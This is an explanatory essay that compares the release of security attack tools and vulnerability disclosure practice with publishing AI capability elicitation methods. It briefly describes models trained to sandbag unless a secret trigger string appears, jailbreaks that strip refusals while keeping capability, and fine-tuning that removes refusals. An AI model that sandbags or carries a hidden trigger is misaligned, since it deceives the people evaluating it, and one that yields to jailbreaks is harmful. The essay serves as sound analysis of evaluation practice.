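# Releasing Attack Tools in Computer Security as a Precedent for Publishing AI Elicitation Methods

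## What are attack tools and elicitation methods?

An attack tool, or offensive security tool, is software that people build to test a computer system's defences by attacking it. Security researchers have published such tools for decades, along with details of the flaws they exploit, and have argued for about as long over whether defenders or attackers gain more from it. Part of testing an AI model is capability elicitation, which means getting better work out of the model than a plain question would. Testers do this because a test that misses some of what a model can do may miss the dangerous part. Elicitation occasionally produces a method that makes a model much better at something. Testers now face a similar choice about whether to publish such methods, since the readers will include both other testers and people who want the model's help to do harm.

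### The life of one flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should prevent. NIST, the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, and most of them describe a weakness that someone could exploit.

Suppose a company sells Larder, a program that offices use to store and share files. Larder requires a password to open a folder, but one rarely used kind of request skips the check, so a stranger who sends that request can read any file. The flaw goes through several stages, and CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives their usual names (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers handle reports of such flaws).

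A researcher who notices the odd request has discovered the vulnerability. To confirm it, she writes twenty lines of code that send the request and fetch one harmless file. This is exploit code, meaning code that makes use of a vulnerability. The term covers everything from a bare demonstration like hers to a working attack, although some definitions cover only attacks. Brooklyn College's *Information Security*, for example, describes an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system.

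She reports the flaw to the company. Its engineers run her code, see the file come back and confirm the report. They rank it against other reports and write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, in this case by adding the missing password check. The company then announces the flaw and the patch together, and the offices that use Larder can install the new version.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a vulnerability tells the vendor privately first and publishes the details after a patch is released or a deadline passes. A finder who instead publishes all the details on the first day, without waiting for a patch, is practicing full disclosure.

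A patch on the company's website protects nobody until somebody installs it. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* makes this point by calling disclosure "a process, not an event" and by treating the deployer, who has to install the fix, as a separate role from the finder and the vendor. One office updates Larder the same evening, while another relies on a contractor who visits twice a year, so its copy stays vulnerable for months.

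During those months a volunteer rewrites the researcher's code as a module for Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploit code for penetration testing. Running the original twenty lines took some understanding of Larder and a little editing, but a user of the module only has to enter the target's address.

Such a tool is used for penetration testing, which the University at Albany (2019) defines as security testing in which authorised evaluators mimic real attacks to find ways around a system's security features. A red team does this on a larger scale. NIST's entry *red team* defines it as a group with permission to act as a potential adversary would, to demonstrate what a successful attack does and which defences work. If the second office hires a red team, the team will load the Larder module, read the payroll files, look for a way from that server to others, and note whether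 anyone in the office noticed. Then it writes a report, and the contractor comes early this year. An intruder could use the same module to go through the same steps up to the report, but without the office's permission.

### Forms of elicitation

Capability elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. Testers need it because a model's performance on a task depends heavily on how the task is set and what the model has to work with, as well as on its training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, cites research that estimates the gains from such techniques to be similar to those from using five to twenty times more training compute.

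The easiest elicitation method is prompting, which changes only the text given to the model and takes no skill beyond typing. A tester can give the model a bare question, or the same question with an instruction to reason step by step before answering. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) uses these as its two simplest conditions. A tester can also use few-shot prompting, which puts a few examples of the wanted behaviour before the question. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) illustrates this with short questions and one-word answers, which lead the model to answer the next question just as briefly.

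Tools and agent scaffolds take more work. A language model by itself only produces text. An agent scaffold is a program that gives the model tools and memory and lets it work in repeated steps. When the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and puts the result into the next prompt, so if the model's code crashes, it can try something different.

This is often simpler than it sounds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) examined scaffolds meant to improve a weak model's performance and found that the most common techniques were forcing answers into the right format, handling different kinds of question differently, and requiring the model to reason before it answers. On one benchmark, which tests whether a model can keep track of what a character in a story has seen, many scaffolds answered by fixed rules and hardly needed the model. A high score with a scaffold therefore partly reflects the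 work of whoever wrote the scaffold. Because the common techniques are simple, a competent engineer could also rebuild much of a typical scaffold without having seen a published one, which is relevant to how much publication reveals.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) divides elicitation methods into those that modify only the input and those that modify the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The models it studies include some that researchers trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a secret string. It describes fine-tuning as a strong method against such models because a few correct demonstrations can restore the hidden ability.

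It is unclear where training stops being elicitation, since with enough of it a model may learn to do something it could not do before. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training counts as elicitation if it only makes the model more reliable at behaviour already within its reach, and as creation if it extends what the model can reach. In practice, "within reach" depends on how many tries an experimenter is willing to run before concluding that the model never produces the behaviour.

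Fine-tuning also requires access that prompting does not. A developer can fine-tune its own model, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and fine-tune it, and the developer can no longer change or withdraw every copy.

### Ten tries instead of one

Repeated sampling means giving a model the same prompt many times and keeping the best answer. Simple arithmetic on this method shows how much the results of two honest tests of the same model can differ.

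Suppose a model solves a certain programming task in 20% of independent tries. The chance that it fails ten tries in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so it has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Allowing ten tries instead of one therefore raises the reported success rate from 20% to about 89%. The difference between what a model does in a given test and what it could do with better elicitation is called the elicitation gap. Here the gap is about 69 percentage points, with no change to the model or the prompt.

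The 89% holds only if somebody can recognise the correct answer among the ten. A user who picks one at random has a 20% chance of being right. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coverage, the share of problems that at least one answer solves, from precision, the ability to identify the correct answer. On a set of maths problems, a small Llama 3 model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Among the automatic methods tested for choosing a final answer, such as a majority vote, the largest improvement was only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Correct program code is easier to identify because a user can run it against tests.

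Even a decent checker's mistakes greatly reduce the gain from repeated tries. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers, and a user takes the first answer it accepts. Each try produces an accepted correct answer with probability 0.2 and an accepted wrong answer with probability 0.08, so about 71% of first acceptances are correct. Over ten tries, the user gets a correct answer about 69% of the time, and more tries cannot raise that above about 71%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises anyone who relies on automated checking for safety decisions to remeasure the checker's error rate whenever the model that produces the answers changes.

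The other catch is that the calculation applies to a single task with a 20% chance of success on each try, not to a 20% average over many tasks. If a model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten tries leave the average at 20%. Real results lie in between. Brown and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model a set of real software bugs, and it fixed 15.9% of them with one try each and 56% with 250. If every bug had carried the same 15.9% chance, 250 tries would have fixed practically all of them. In another of their experiments, a family of older models made 10,000 tries at each of a set of programming-contest problems and solved none.

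Testers report such results as pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k tries solves. To estimate it, Brown and colleagues draw a larger batch of N answers to each task, count the C correct ones, and average this quantity over the tasks:

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the batch are all wrong. AI developers also use the measure in tests for dangerous abilities. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions pass@5 results in evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

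So a score means little without a description of the elicitation method, which is often missing. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. People easily confuse this with elicitation, which raises what a model can do, because both can turn a useless answer into a useful one. A jailbreak removes a refusal without adding any skill. Suppose one model cannot find the flaw in Larder, and another finds it but declines to write the exploit code. The user gets no exploit code from either model, but better elicitation might help with the first, and a jailbreak might help with the second.

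The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) treats elicitation and jailbreaking separately. It covers elicitation in its instructions to developers on measuring a model's capabilities, and jailbreaking in its instructions on testing whether their safeguards hold under attack.

Elicitation and the removal of refusals still overlap, because most tests count a refusal as a failure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has published elicitation guidelines that class ethical refusals as "spurious" failures, along with those caused by a badly formatted prompt. METR calls its recommendations reasoned guesses, but it considers refusals weak evidence about a model's underlying ability because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove them. The European code also calls for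 evaluation teams to have the resources to find and fix refusals that would make a model look weaker than it is. A tester who follows this advice removes refusals as part of elicitation, and one round of fine-tuning may both remove refusals and draw out the model's abilities.

Someone intent on misuse may also want both jailbreaks and elicitation methods. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined jailbreaks with separate elicitation prompts on Anthropic's models. The jailbreaks reduced the weakest model's benchmark performance by 33.1% on average, but the strongest model's by only 7.7%.

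### The comparison, and a first difference

Red teams and AI evaluators both work by imitating an adversary. A penetration test that uses weaker methods than a real intruder would makes a system look safer than it is, and so does a capability test that uses weaker elicitation than a real misuser would. The European code therefore requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. The AI Security Institute says it researches these techniques because testers without them may underestimate what skilled or malicious users could accomplish. Both professions therefore need methods that their adversaries also want, and publishing those methods makes them available to testers and adversaries alike.

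How much the Metasploit module helps intruders or a red team depends on what they already had. Uplift is the extra ability that a tool, model or publication gives someone beyond what they would have had without it. If intruders had been secretly reading files through Larder for a year, the module gives them almost no uplift, while a red team that had never heard of the flaw gains a good deal. These intruders have counterfactual possession, meaning they would have the knowledge even if nobody had published it. If only the researcher had known about the flaw, the uplift to intruders could be large.

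The two kinds of publication first differ in what happens to a method after its release. The Larder module exploits one flaw in one program. It stops working at any office that installs the patch, and the office loses nothing of value, because no honest user needed to send a request that skips the password check.

Unlike attack tools, elicitation methods often don't exploit a flaw. A scaffold that lets a model run its code, read the error and try again helps a student with an assignment in the same way that it helps a criminal with malware. A developer who tried to stop models from benefiting from such scaffolds would make the product worse for everyone, and has a strong commercial reason to help models benefit more. Jailbreaks are more like attack tools, because a developer can train a model to resist a published jailbreak or filter it out, and ordinary users lose little if the filter is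 accurate.

The contrast has exceptions. Some elicitation is narrow. For example, fine-tuning on examples of one dangerous task may do little for ordinary work. Methods can also lose their usefulness over time. The AI Security Institute describes current ones as often inconsistent and hard to transfer from one model or task to another, so a prompt or scaffold that works well today may add nothing to next year's model. But that decline comes from changes in the models, which follow no set schedule, whereas the owner of a Larder server can make the module useless against that server in an afternoon.

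## Why do security researchers warn the vendor before they publish?

A researcher who reports a flaw only to the vendor gives it time to write a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. But the vendor may do nothing, since patches cost money and customers don't complain about a flaw they don't know about. This is why coordinated disclosure usually comes with a deadline. Researchers and vendors argued for years before this became normal practice, and in 2026 AI tools began to undermine it by making flaws much harder to keep secret.

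### How the deadline became normal

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that secrecy about flaws was the norm in the early years of computer networks (Schneier, 2001). Full disclosure developed as an alternative on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where researchers posted the details of flaws to all subscribers, including people who ran vulnerable systems and people who wanted to break into them.

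Schneier became one of the best-known defenders of full disclosure. In *Debating Full Disclosure*, he argues that secrecy works only if attackers can't find flaws on their own and vendors will spend money fixing flaws that nobody knows about. He considers both assumptions false. He also thought vague warnings weren't enough, because, as he told the journalist Buckley, a vendor can simply deny a report that lacks details.

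In 2000, a hacker called Rain Forest Puppy tried to turn the dispute into a set of rules. The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, drew on more than 400 suggestions. It gives a vendor five working days to answer a report. In response to vendors who wanted longer, it states that researchers technically owe them nothing. After the first reply, the vendor is asked to send an update at least every five working days. If the vendor goes silent, the researcher may publish, but a vendor that stays in contact should get as much time as it reasonably needs to make a patch.

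Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, wanted researchers to withhold more detail. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, blamed them for helping the people who wrote Code Red, Nimda and other computer worms that had caused billions of dollars of damage in the previous year. Each worm exploited a flaw after somebody had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting it, and some contained the published exploit code unchanged. Culp argued that administrators don't need such instructions, because they can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works. He compared publishing the instructions to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema.

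Smith, writing on Linux.com, quoted Schneier's answer to this: "there actually is a fire". The flaws exist whether or not anyone describes them. Schneier (2008) later made a similar point about responsibility in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, praising a Dutch court for ruling that the chip maker NXP had suffered from selling a flawed chip, not from the article that described the flaw.

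Culp and Schneier disagreed less about warning the vendor than this exchange suggests. Culp approved of telling the vendor first and waiting for the patch, which he said most researchers already did. He objected to publishing working instructions, even after the patch was out. His evidence also shows that a patch achieves little by itself. Vendors had released patches for the flaws that the worms exploited as much as a year before the attacks, but few people had installed them.

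Schneier had also claimed that only full disclosure forces vendors to fix their products. Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure*, a blog post about a dispute at a 2006 security conference, replied that the threat of full disclosure is what forces them. If so, a researcher can get most of the benefit without publishing early, as long as vendors believe she would do it. Somebody has to carry out the threat occasionally for vendors to keep believing it. Stewart and Cross (2013), in *Lessons learned*, described roughly this compromise, in which many independent researchers coordinated with vendors and the possibility of full disclosure kept the vendors working on fixes.

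Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, popularised a 90-day limit, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. MDSec's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats 90 days as a guideline and allows longer if the vendor reports its progress and agrees a timeline. Rapid7, a security company, typically publishes about 60 days after it first tries to reach the vendor.

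### How long should the secret last?

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) study how a public-interest body such as CERT/CC should set this protected period. Its length affects both the speed and quality of the vendor's patch. A much simpler model is enough to show why neither instant publication nor open-ended secrecy is generally best.

Suppose a vendor needs at least *m* days to write a sound patch but would take longer, *v* days, if nobody pressed it. Attackers searching on their own find the flaw at a small, constant rate λ per day, so the chance that they have it by day *t* is 1 − e^(−λt). Users suffer an amount of harm *a* on each day of secret attacks, and a larger amount *b* on each day when the flaw is public and no patch exists.

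If the researcher publishes at once, the vendor hurries and users are exposed for *m* days, at a cost of *bm*. If she keeps the secret for *D* days, and the patch arrives at the end of them, the expected cost is

$$a\int_0^{D}\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt$$

With no deadline, *D* is *v*. A deadline just long enough for a hurried vendor reduces *D* to *m*. Such a deadline leads to less expected harm than instant publication, because secret attacks do less damage than open ones and may not happen at all. It also leads to less expected harm than open-ended secrecy, because the secret doesn't have to last as long.

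For example, suppose that Larder's engineers can write their patch in 30 days but would take 300 without a deadline, and that attackers have a 22% chance per year of finding the flaw. Suppose also that a day of secret attacks does 1 unit of harm and a day of open attacks does 5. The expected harm is then 150 units with instant publication, about 29 with secrecy and no deadline, and about 0.3 with a 30-day deadline. Keeping the secret ten times as long does more than ninety times as much harm because each extra day gives attackers more time to find the flaw and, if they have already found it, another day to use it.

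The model leaves out the quality of the patch. Buckley reports that in June 2001 Microsoft had to reissue a patch for its Exchange mail server twice after an error in it made servers hang. The best deadline is therefore probably somewhat longer than the minimum. The researcher doesn't know the minimum, which varies between flaws, so a round number like 90 days is a guess that has to work for most of them.

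A more important assumption is that open attacks do more damage than secret ones. This could be false if users can protect themselves as soon as they know about a flaw. An office that can manage without Larder for a month could switch it off, so it would benefit from hearing about the flaw on the first day. The case for full disclosure before a patch is strongest for flaws of this kind. Rich (2007), in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture*, argued that such flaws are unusual, since most users have neither the time nor the skill to protect themselves and must wait for the vendor. Stewart and Cross describe a Windows flaw that a researcher published without coordination in 2010. Microsoft then offered temporary workarounds, but attacks were still reaching many victims in many countries by the end of the month.

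### Would anyone else have found it?

If attackers never rediscovered flaws (λ = 0), secrecy would do no harm, and the researcher might do best to tell nobody. Rescorla examined this possibility in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, using data from the early 2000s, and came close to endorsing it.

He compares two choices for a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. She can report it, in which case the vendor announces the flaw and the patch together, or she can keep quiet. His "disclosure" is thus the careful kind that Culp approved of, and the argument counts against warning the vendor at all. An announcement leads to attacks on everyone who is slow to install the patch, at a cost of C_pub. Silence costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p_r. Users then suffer a period of secret attacks, C_priv, followed by the public attacks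 once the flaw becomes known. Reporting therefore reduces the expected cost of intrusions only if

$$p_r\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

For example, if the secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as the public ones, a report is justified only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

Nobody can observe p_r directly, so Rescorla estimated it from the rate at which people find flaws. If a version of a program contains a limited number of flaws and researchers are depleting them, discoveries should become rarer over time, and each remaining flaw has a fair chance of being found. If the rate stays level, the supply of flaws is effectively unlimited and two people will rarely find the same one. Rescorla examined 1,391 vulnerabilities from an index that NIST maintained and found little sign of a decline. Four programs he examined separately, including Windows NT 4.0, showed no significant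 downward trend. When he grouped the flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

Rescorla's most generous analysis pooled all the data and ignored biases that exaggerate the decline. The curve he fitted implies about a 22% chance that somebody finds a given flaw within a year, and about 6% within 90 days. On those figures, a vendor could take three months over a patch at fairly low risk. He also cites a study of the Linux and BSD kernels that suggests a higher risk. It put the average lifetime of a bug at 1.8 years, compared with about four years on his curve, but it counted ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities, and ordinary bugs are probably easier to find.

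Rescorla argues that even if attackers will eventually find every flaw, people would rather suffer the attacks later than now. At an annual discount rate of 3%, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if it would do about 12% more damage when attackers find it first than when a researcher reports it. At a rate of 12%, it would have to do about 52% more. He doubts that the difference is that large, partly because of a claim that attackers' secrets leak after about a month on average.

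Later evidence counts against that last claim. Stewart and Cross cite a Symantec study of flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average. Many such attacks are aimed at a few targets, so a long period of secret use needn't mean enormous damage, but it does suggest that Rescorla's C_priv was too low.

To estimate p_r, Rescorla also assumed that people find flaws in random order, so that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. He thought this was approximately right because different researchers look at different parts of a program, though he accepted that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find. The assumption becomes less accurate as more researchers use the same tools on the same code. Rescorla had poor data and presented his results cautiously. He limited the argument to routine flaws of known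 types and concluded only that the evidence didn't show a benefit large enough to justify the effort.

### Secrets that lasted hours

In 2026 Himanshu Anand, a firewall analyst at Cloudflare, argued that AI had made the 90-day window obsolete. According to The Decoder, he said the window makes sense only if probably no one else has found the bug, anyone else will be slow to find it, the vendor has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. He cited recent cases against all four assumptions.

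In April Anand reported a flaw in an online store that let anyone buy goods for nothing, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. Rescorla's generous curve gives about a 3% chance of at least one rediscovery in that time. An employee who sorted such reports told him that once somebody finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. The case fits the idea that people who run similar models on the same software find the same flaws. We can't infer a general rate of rediscovery from it, because a free checkout may have been unusually easy to notice and Anand chose the example to make a point. The count also leaves out anyone who found the flaw but didn't report it, and nobody knows how many did.

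Anand also compared the source code of React, a popular framework for building websites, before and after a set of security patches. With a language model's help, he had a working exploit in 30 minutes. He says this used to take experienced engineers days. Securosis' *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, posted no later than January 2007, had already reported that exploits appeared within hours or days of a disclosure, partly because of tools like Metasploit. But that post was about cases where the finder had published the full details, whereas Anand worked from the patch.

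The Linux case involved an embargo, an agreement among the people who know about a flaw to stay silent until a set date. Hyunwoo Kim found a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, later known as Dirty Frag, and negotiated a five-day embargo with the organisations that distribute Linux so that they could prepare patches together. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of vulnerability published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day. Even five days was too long to keep the flaw secret, so a 90-day embargo would have failed too.

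Attackers may not need anyone to publish the flaw or the patch. Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, an open-source developer who gave his AI agents only a rough idea of a reported flaw. They found it, and he could have exploited it well before the public patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises his article. The programmer Simon Willison commented that existing embargo practices in open source seem incompatible with discovery at this speed.

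Some researchers have stopped warning vendors. On June 27, 2026, a pseudonymous researcher called "bikini" began publishing Exploitarium, a collection that grew within days to more than 30 exploits for unpatched flaws in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the VLC media player. According to Infosecurity Magazine, bikini used an OpenAI model to search the code for irregularities, checked them by hand, and told none of the projects' maintainers before publishing. Bikini had used coordinated disclosure before but now considered open disclosure better in "99% of circumstances", because it speeds up patching and limits attackers who may already know about the flaws. Bikini also argued that newcomers learn more from flaws in current software than from old ones that require them to install outdated versions.

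The results so far partly support both sides. Thirteen of the flaws received identifiers in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and maintainers patched some of them. The most severe was in libssh2, a component that other programs use to make secure connections. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst, told the magazine that attackers were exploiting it. At the time, its maintainers had written a fix but hadn't formally released it. However, the security company VulnCheck credited a different researcher with reporting that flaw, so bikini wasn't the only person to find it, and the attackers may not have needed Exploitarium either. Andrews wrote 44 detection rules for defenders in response to the collection, but said that other researchers had dismissed some of its contents as low-impact noise.

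Bikini's argument about attackers who already know is the usual one from rediscovery, and AI has made it stronger, but it still doesn't justify giving no notice. Suppose that independent attackers now find the Larder flaw after 20 days on average instead of several years. In the simple model above, the expected harm from keeping the flaw secret for 30 days rises from about 0.3 units to about 14, still far below the 150 units for instant publication. Easy rediscovery is a reason to keep secrets for less time, but skipping the private warning only helps if the maintainers would ignore it or users can protect themselves without a patch.

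### Shorter deadlines, less detail or faster patching

Anand wants researchers to push for shorter deadlines. In the model, this pressure reduces harm only if the vendor can work faster. If Larder's engineers could finish in five days instead of 30, the harm with the faster attackers would fall from about 14 units to about 0.6. If they still needed 30 days and the researcher published after ten, it would rise to about 102, because users would spend 20 days exposed to open attacks. Small open-source projects with volunteer maintainers are more likely to be unable to speed up, so a shorter deadline is more likely to harm their users.

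Publishing less detail seems less promising than it did in 2001. Rain Forest Puppy's policy already called it futile to announce a problem without full exploit details, since other researchers would then be likely to find it too. Madhavapeddy's experience suggests that others are now likely to find a problem even from a rumour. A patch also reveals what it changes, as Anand showed with React. Rescorla noted that a closed-source vendor might hide security fixes in a regular release, although he had heard rumours that attackers took those releases apart too. Leaving out the exploit code probably still stops people with little skill and no capable AI agent, the group that worried Culp most.

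Faster patching helps in every case described here. It shortens the time the vendor needs secrecy, and quick installation is the only one of the three remedies that does much about an exploit built from the patch itself. Anand therefore tells vendors to start work when a report arrives and administrators to install patches immediately, without waiting for the monthly maintenance window. InfoQ's summary of Madhavapeddy's article also calls for faster patching and releases. Speed can also do harm, as it did in 2001 when Microsoft's patch stopped its customers' mail servers.

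AI affects both sides of Rescorla's inequality. It makes flaws easier to rediscover, which raises p_r and strengthens the case for reporting them. It also speeds up exploit development, which raises C_pub, the damage that follows an announcement, and weakens that case unless users patch faster too. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models vendors, users and a hacker as players in a game, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for unknown flaws with little effort. AI has made searching easier, so more software probably meets that condition now, but disclosure may still not be the best policy for it.

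Some disclosure policies already account for rediscovery. Under MDSec's policy, the company publishes immediately if another party reports the same flaw before the agreed date. This makes sense when duplicate reports are rare and a second one suggests that knowledge of the flaw is spreading. If all eleven finders of the online store's flaw had followed this policy and known about each other, the second report would have led to immediate publication, whether or not the vendor had a patch.

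## Should attack tools be released to everyone?

A researcher who finds a single flaw mostly has to decide when to publish, because a patch will eventually make the details harmless wherever people install it. Many attack tools remain useful after any one flaw is patched. If Larder is patched, for example, Metasploit users can still load modules for other flaws. Some tools hardly depend on flaws at all. Command-and-control software, which lets an operator send orders to computers he has already broken into, does much the same things as the software that companies use to manage their own computers remotely. No vendor can patch that away, so there is no reason to delay release for 90 days. The author of such a tool has to decide who should get it, and that decision will have effects for years.

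### How Metasploit began

In 2003 H. D. Moore was a penetration tester at a small security company whose customers included credit unions and small banks. He and his colleagues relied on exploit code that strangers had posted online, but much of it was useless for their work. Moore explained on the podcast The Hacker's Cache that each exploit was a separate program with its targets written into the code, so changing how one worked meant more or less rewriting it. Some of the code contained hidden backdoors. Hackers were also sharing less, he recalled in The Decibel Podcast's *HD Moore, Founder and CEO of Metasploit/ RunZero*, because they lost interest once companies were using their work commercially.

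Moore's managers wouldn't pay for a replacement, so he wrote Metasploit in his spare time. According to Moore (2010), in *Metasploit and Money*, the first version came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits, and the people who didn't ignore it mostly told him to drop it. Version 2.0 followed in April 2004 with 19 exploits and 27 payloads. A payload is the code that an exploit runs on the target after getting in, such as code that lets the tester see and control the screen. Metasploit kept the two separate so that users could combine them, which allowed up to 19 × 27 = 513 attacks, though not every payload fits every target. One new exploit could therefore add up to 27 attacks. Patching the flaw it used would block those attacks, but the payloads could be reused with new exploits.

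Moore wrote in Rapid7's *Metasploit Rising* (2009) that he released all this to everyone to get security information to the professionals who needed it. He told The Decibel Podcast that he also wanted to pressure vendors. A group of large software companies was promoting disclosure rules that would have stopped researchers from sharing exploits, and he thought vendors would take security seriously only if exploits were widely available. Finally, he wanted to stay out of jail. The law on publishing exploits was unclear, and he reasoned that an author could either control a tool tightly or spread it so widely that even the people who wanted to prosecute him would depend on it.

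Many people wanted Moore to stop publishing exploits. Microsoft employees left voicemails threatening to end his employer's partnership with Microsoft unless it fired him. When Metasploit published an exploit, criminals attacked the project's website and sometimes Moore's employer. Moore says they were already using those exploits and didn't want anyone to fix the flaws. If he is right, publication gave these particular attackers no new capability and made the exploits they already had less useful.

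One of the stories Moore tells in Metasploit's favour also shows how publication can help attackers. A friend of his worked for a company that made cash machines, and used an exploit from Moore's project to show his colleagues that they had to take Windows patches seriously. They ignored him, and a worm called Blaster then used the same flaw to disable their machines. (Moore says his friend had been warning the company for a year, which can't be right, since Microsoft announced the flaw less than a month before Blaster appeared in August 2003.) Moore adds that Blaster used his project's payload, which saved the worm's author some work.

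Rapid7 bought Metasploit in 2009. In Rapid7's *Discovering a New Path in Asset Discovery* (2019), Moore put the number of users at about 33,000 at the time of the sale and, a year or two later, at 200,000 to 300,000 a month. Those figures are download statistics, so they don't show how many of the users were intruders. Moore found out that some early contributors, whom he had known only by their pseudonyms, later worked for cybercriminals. He still believes he was right to release Metasploit.

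### The dispute of 2019 and 2020

In December 2019, BC Security released version 3.0 of Empire, a free program for controlling Windows computers after a break-in. The company said it expected state-backed intruders, malware authors and red teams to keep using Empire. Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer of the security company Mandiant, asked on Twitter why anyone would improve a tool they openly said criminals used. The notes to a podcast episode, *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), collect many of the replies.

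Andrew Thompson, who worked at Mandiant, made a similar case in a blog post that people on both sides later quoted. In a tweet quoted in Miessler's *Comparing Offensive Security Tooling and Gun Control*, he accepted that attack tools help testers serve security but said that releasing them on the public internet isn't the best way to do it. According to a hostile reply, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, he saw "no viable justification" for unrestricted release.

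**Development costs.** Intruders used to have to write their own tools or buy them. Bejtlich's *Security community tools help intruders* argues that most now use public ones, so penetration testers have in effect paid for the intruders' research. The usual reply was that without public tools, capable attackers would build their own, and defenders would know less about them. *Adding to the Dialogue*, a blog post in Thompson's defence, calls this the best opposing argument and accepts that criminals would write their own tools, but argues that paying for them would leave criminals less money for other things they wanted to do.

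Bejtlich doesn't fully accept that the best attackers would have had equivalent tools without public releases. He thinks public researchers are now as good as many of the top groups. When investigators catch one of these groups using a public tool, they can't tell whether it shelved its own version or never had one, even though top groups are the attackers most likely to have their own. Weaker criminals very probably have no version of their own, and once a tool is public they can use it against anyone, whereas the top groups are few and attack a limited range of targets. The claim that capable attackers will manage anyway doesn't apply to these weaker criminals, which I think is why Bejtlich lists proliferation as a separate argument.

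**Detection.** Supporters of release replied that defenders can detect a public tool more easily than a private one, because security vendors can analyse it and update their products to recognise it. The hacker IppSec asked what chance anyone who can't detect open-source tools would have against private ones. Public release helps organisations that can act on what they learn from the tools, but many can't. Miessler quotes a tweet about a 2018 Gartner survey of 3,160 organisations with a chief information officer, 35% of which had no security staff. Another participant in the debate said his employer had a dozen full-time detection engineers and analysts and still struggled to keep up. In a comment on Venture in Security, Bejtlich wrote that attack tools benefit only a "security one percent".

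A small office can buy a detection product that already recognises the popular tools, which partly answers Bejtlich's objection. But somebody still has to respond to the alert, and authors keep changing their tools to avoid detection. Empire 3.0, for example, came with better ways to evade Microsoft's built-in antivirus program. Intruders could download these on the same day as defenders, so the argument that releasing tools helps detection is much stronger for an old tool than for a new way of hiding one. Bejtlich asked only that authors who publish a tool also publish instructions for detecting and stopping it.

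**Attribution.** If only one group uses a certain tool, finding it helps investigators work out who broke in. They lose that clue when anyone can download the tool. Bejtlich considers this important because governments rely on attribution for indictments and diplomatic action. *Misconceptions* more or less concedes the point, calling it an unfortunate reality and telling investigators to use other evidence. An office whose payroll files were stolen gains little from learning which gang took them, so the loss mainly affects governments and the companies that investigate breaches for a living.

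To test defences realistically, red teams need to attack as intruders do, and a successful attack can persuade managers who would ignore a written warning. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* similarly argues that an ethical hack can show the public that a company is wrong to claim its product is secure. Thompson's side agreed that testers need good tools, but denied that strangers need them too. Michael Yip, another participant, pointed out that the defence industry innovates without sharing its work with the enemy.

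*Misconceptions* gives some support to Yip, perhaps unintentionally. It reports that most red teams its author knows keep their tools private so the tools stay useful for longer, and publish them only as a last step. So the most advanced testing already works without public release. Testers at small companies who, like Moore in 2003, lack the time or money to write their own tools would lose more from restrictions.

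The post also argues that restricted tools leak anyway, since a group called the Shadow Brokers stole and published tools belonging to the US National Security Agency. They included EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that criminals then used in the WannaCry ransomware attack. But if a tool stays private for three years before it leaks, ordinary criminals go without it for that time. With an exploit like EternalBlue, the benefit of that delay has to be weighed against the time that users spend without a patch.

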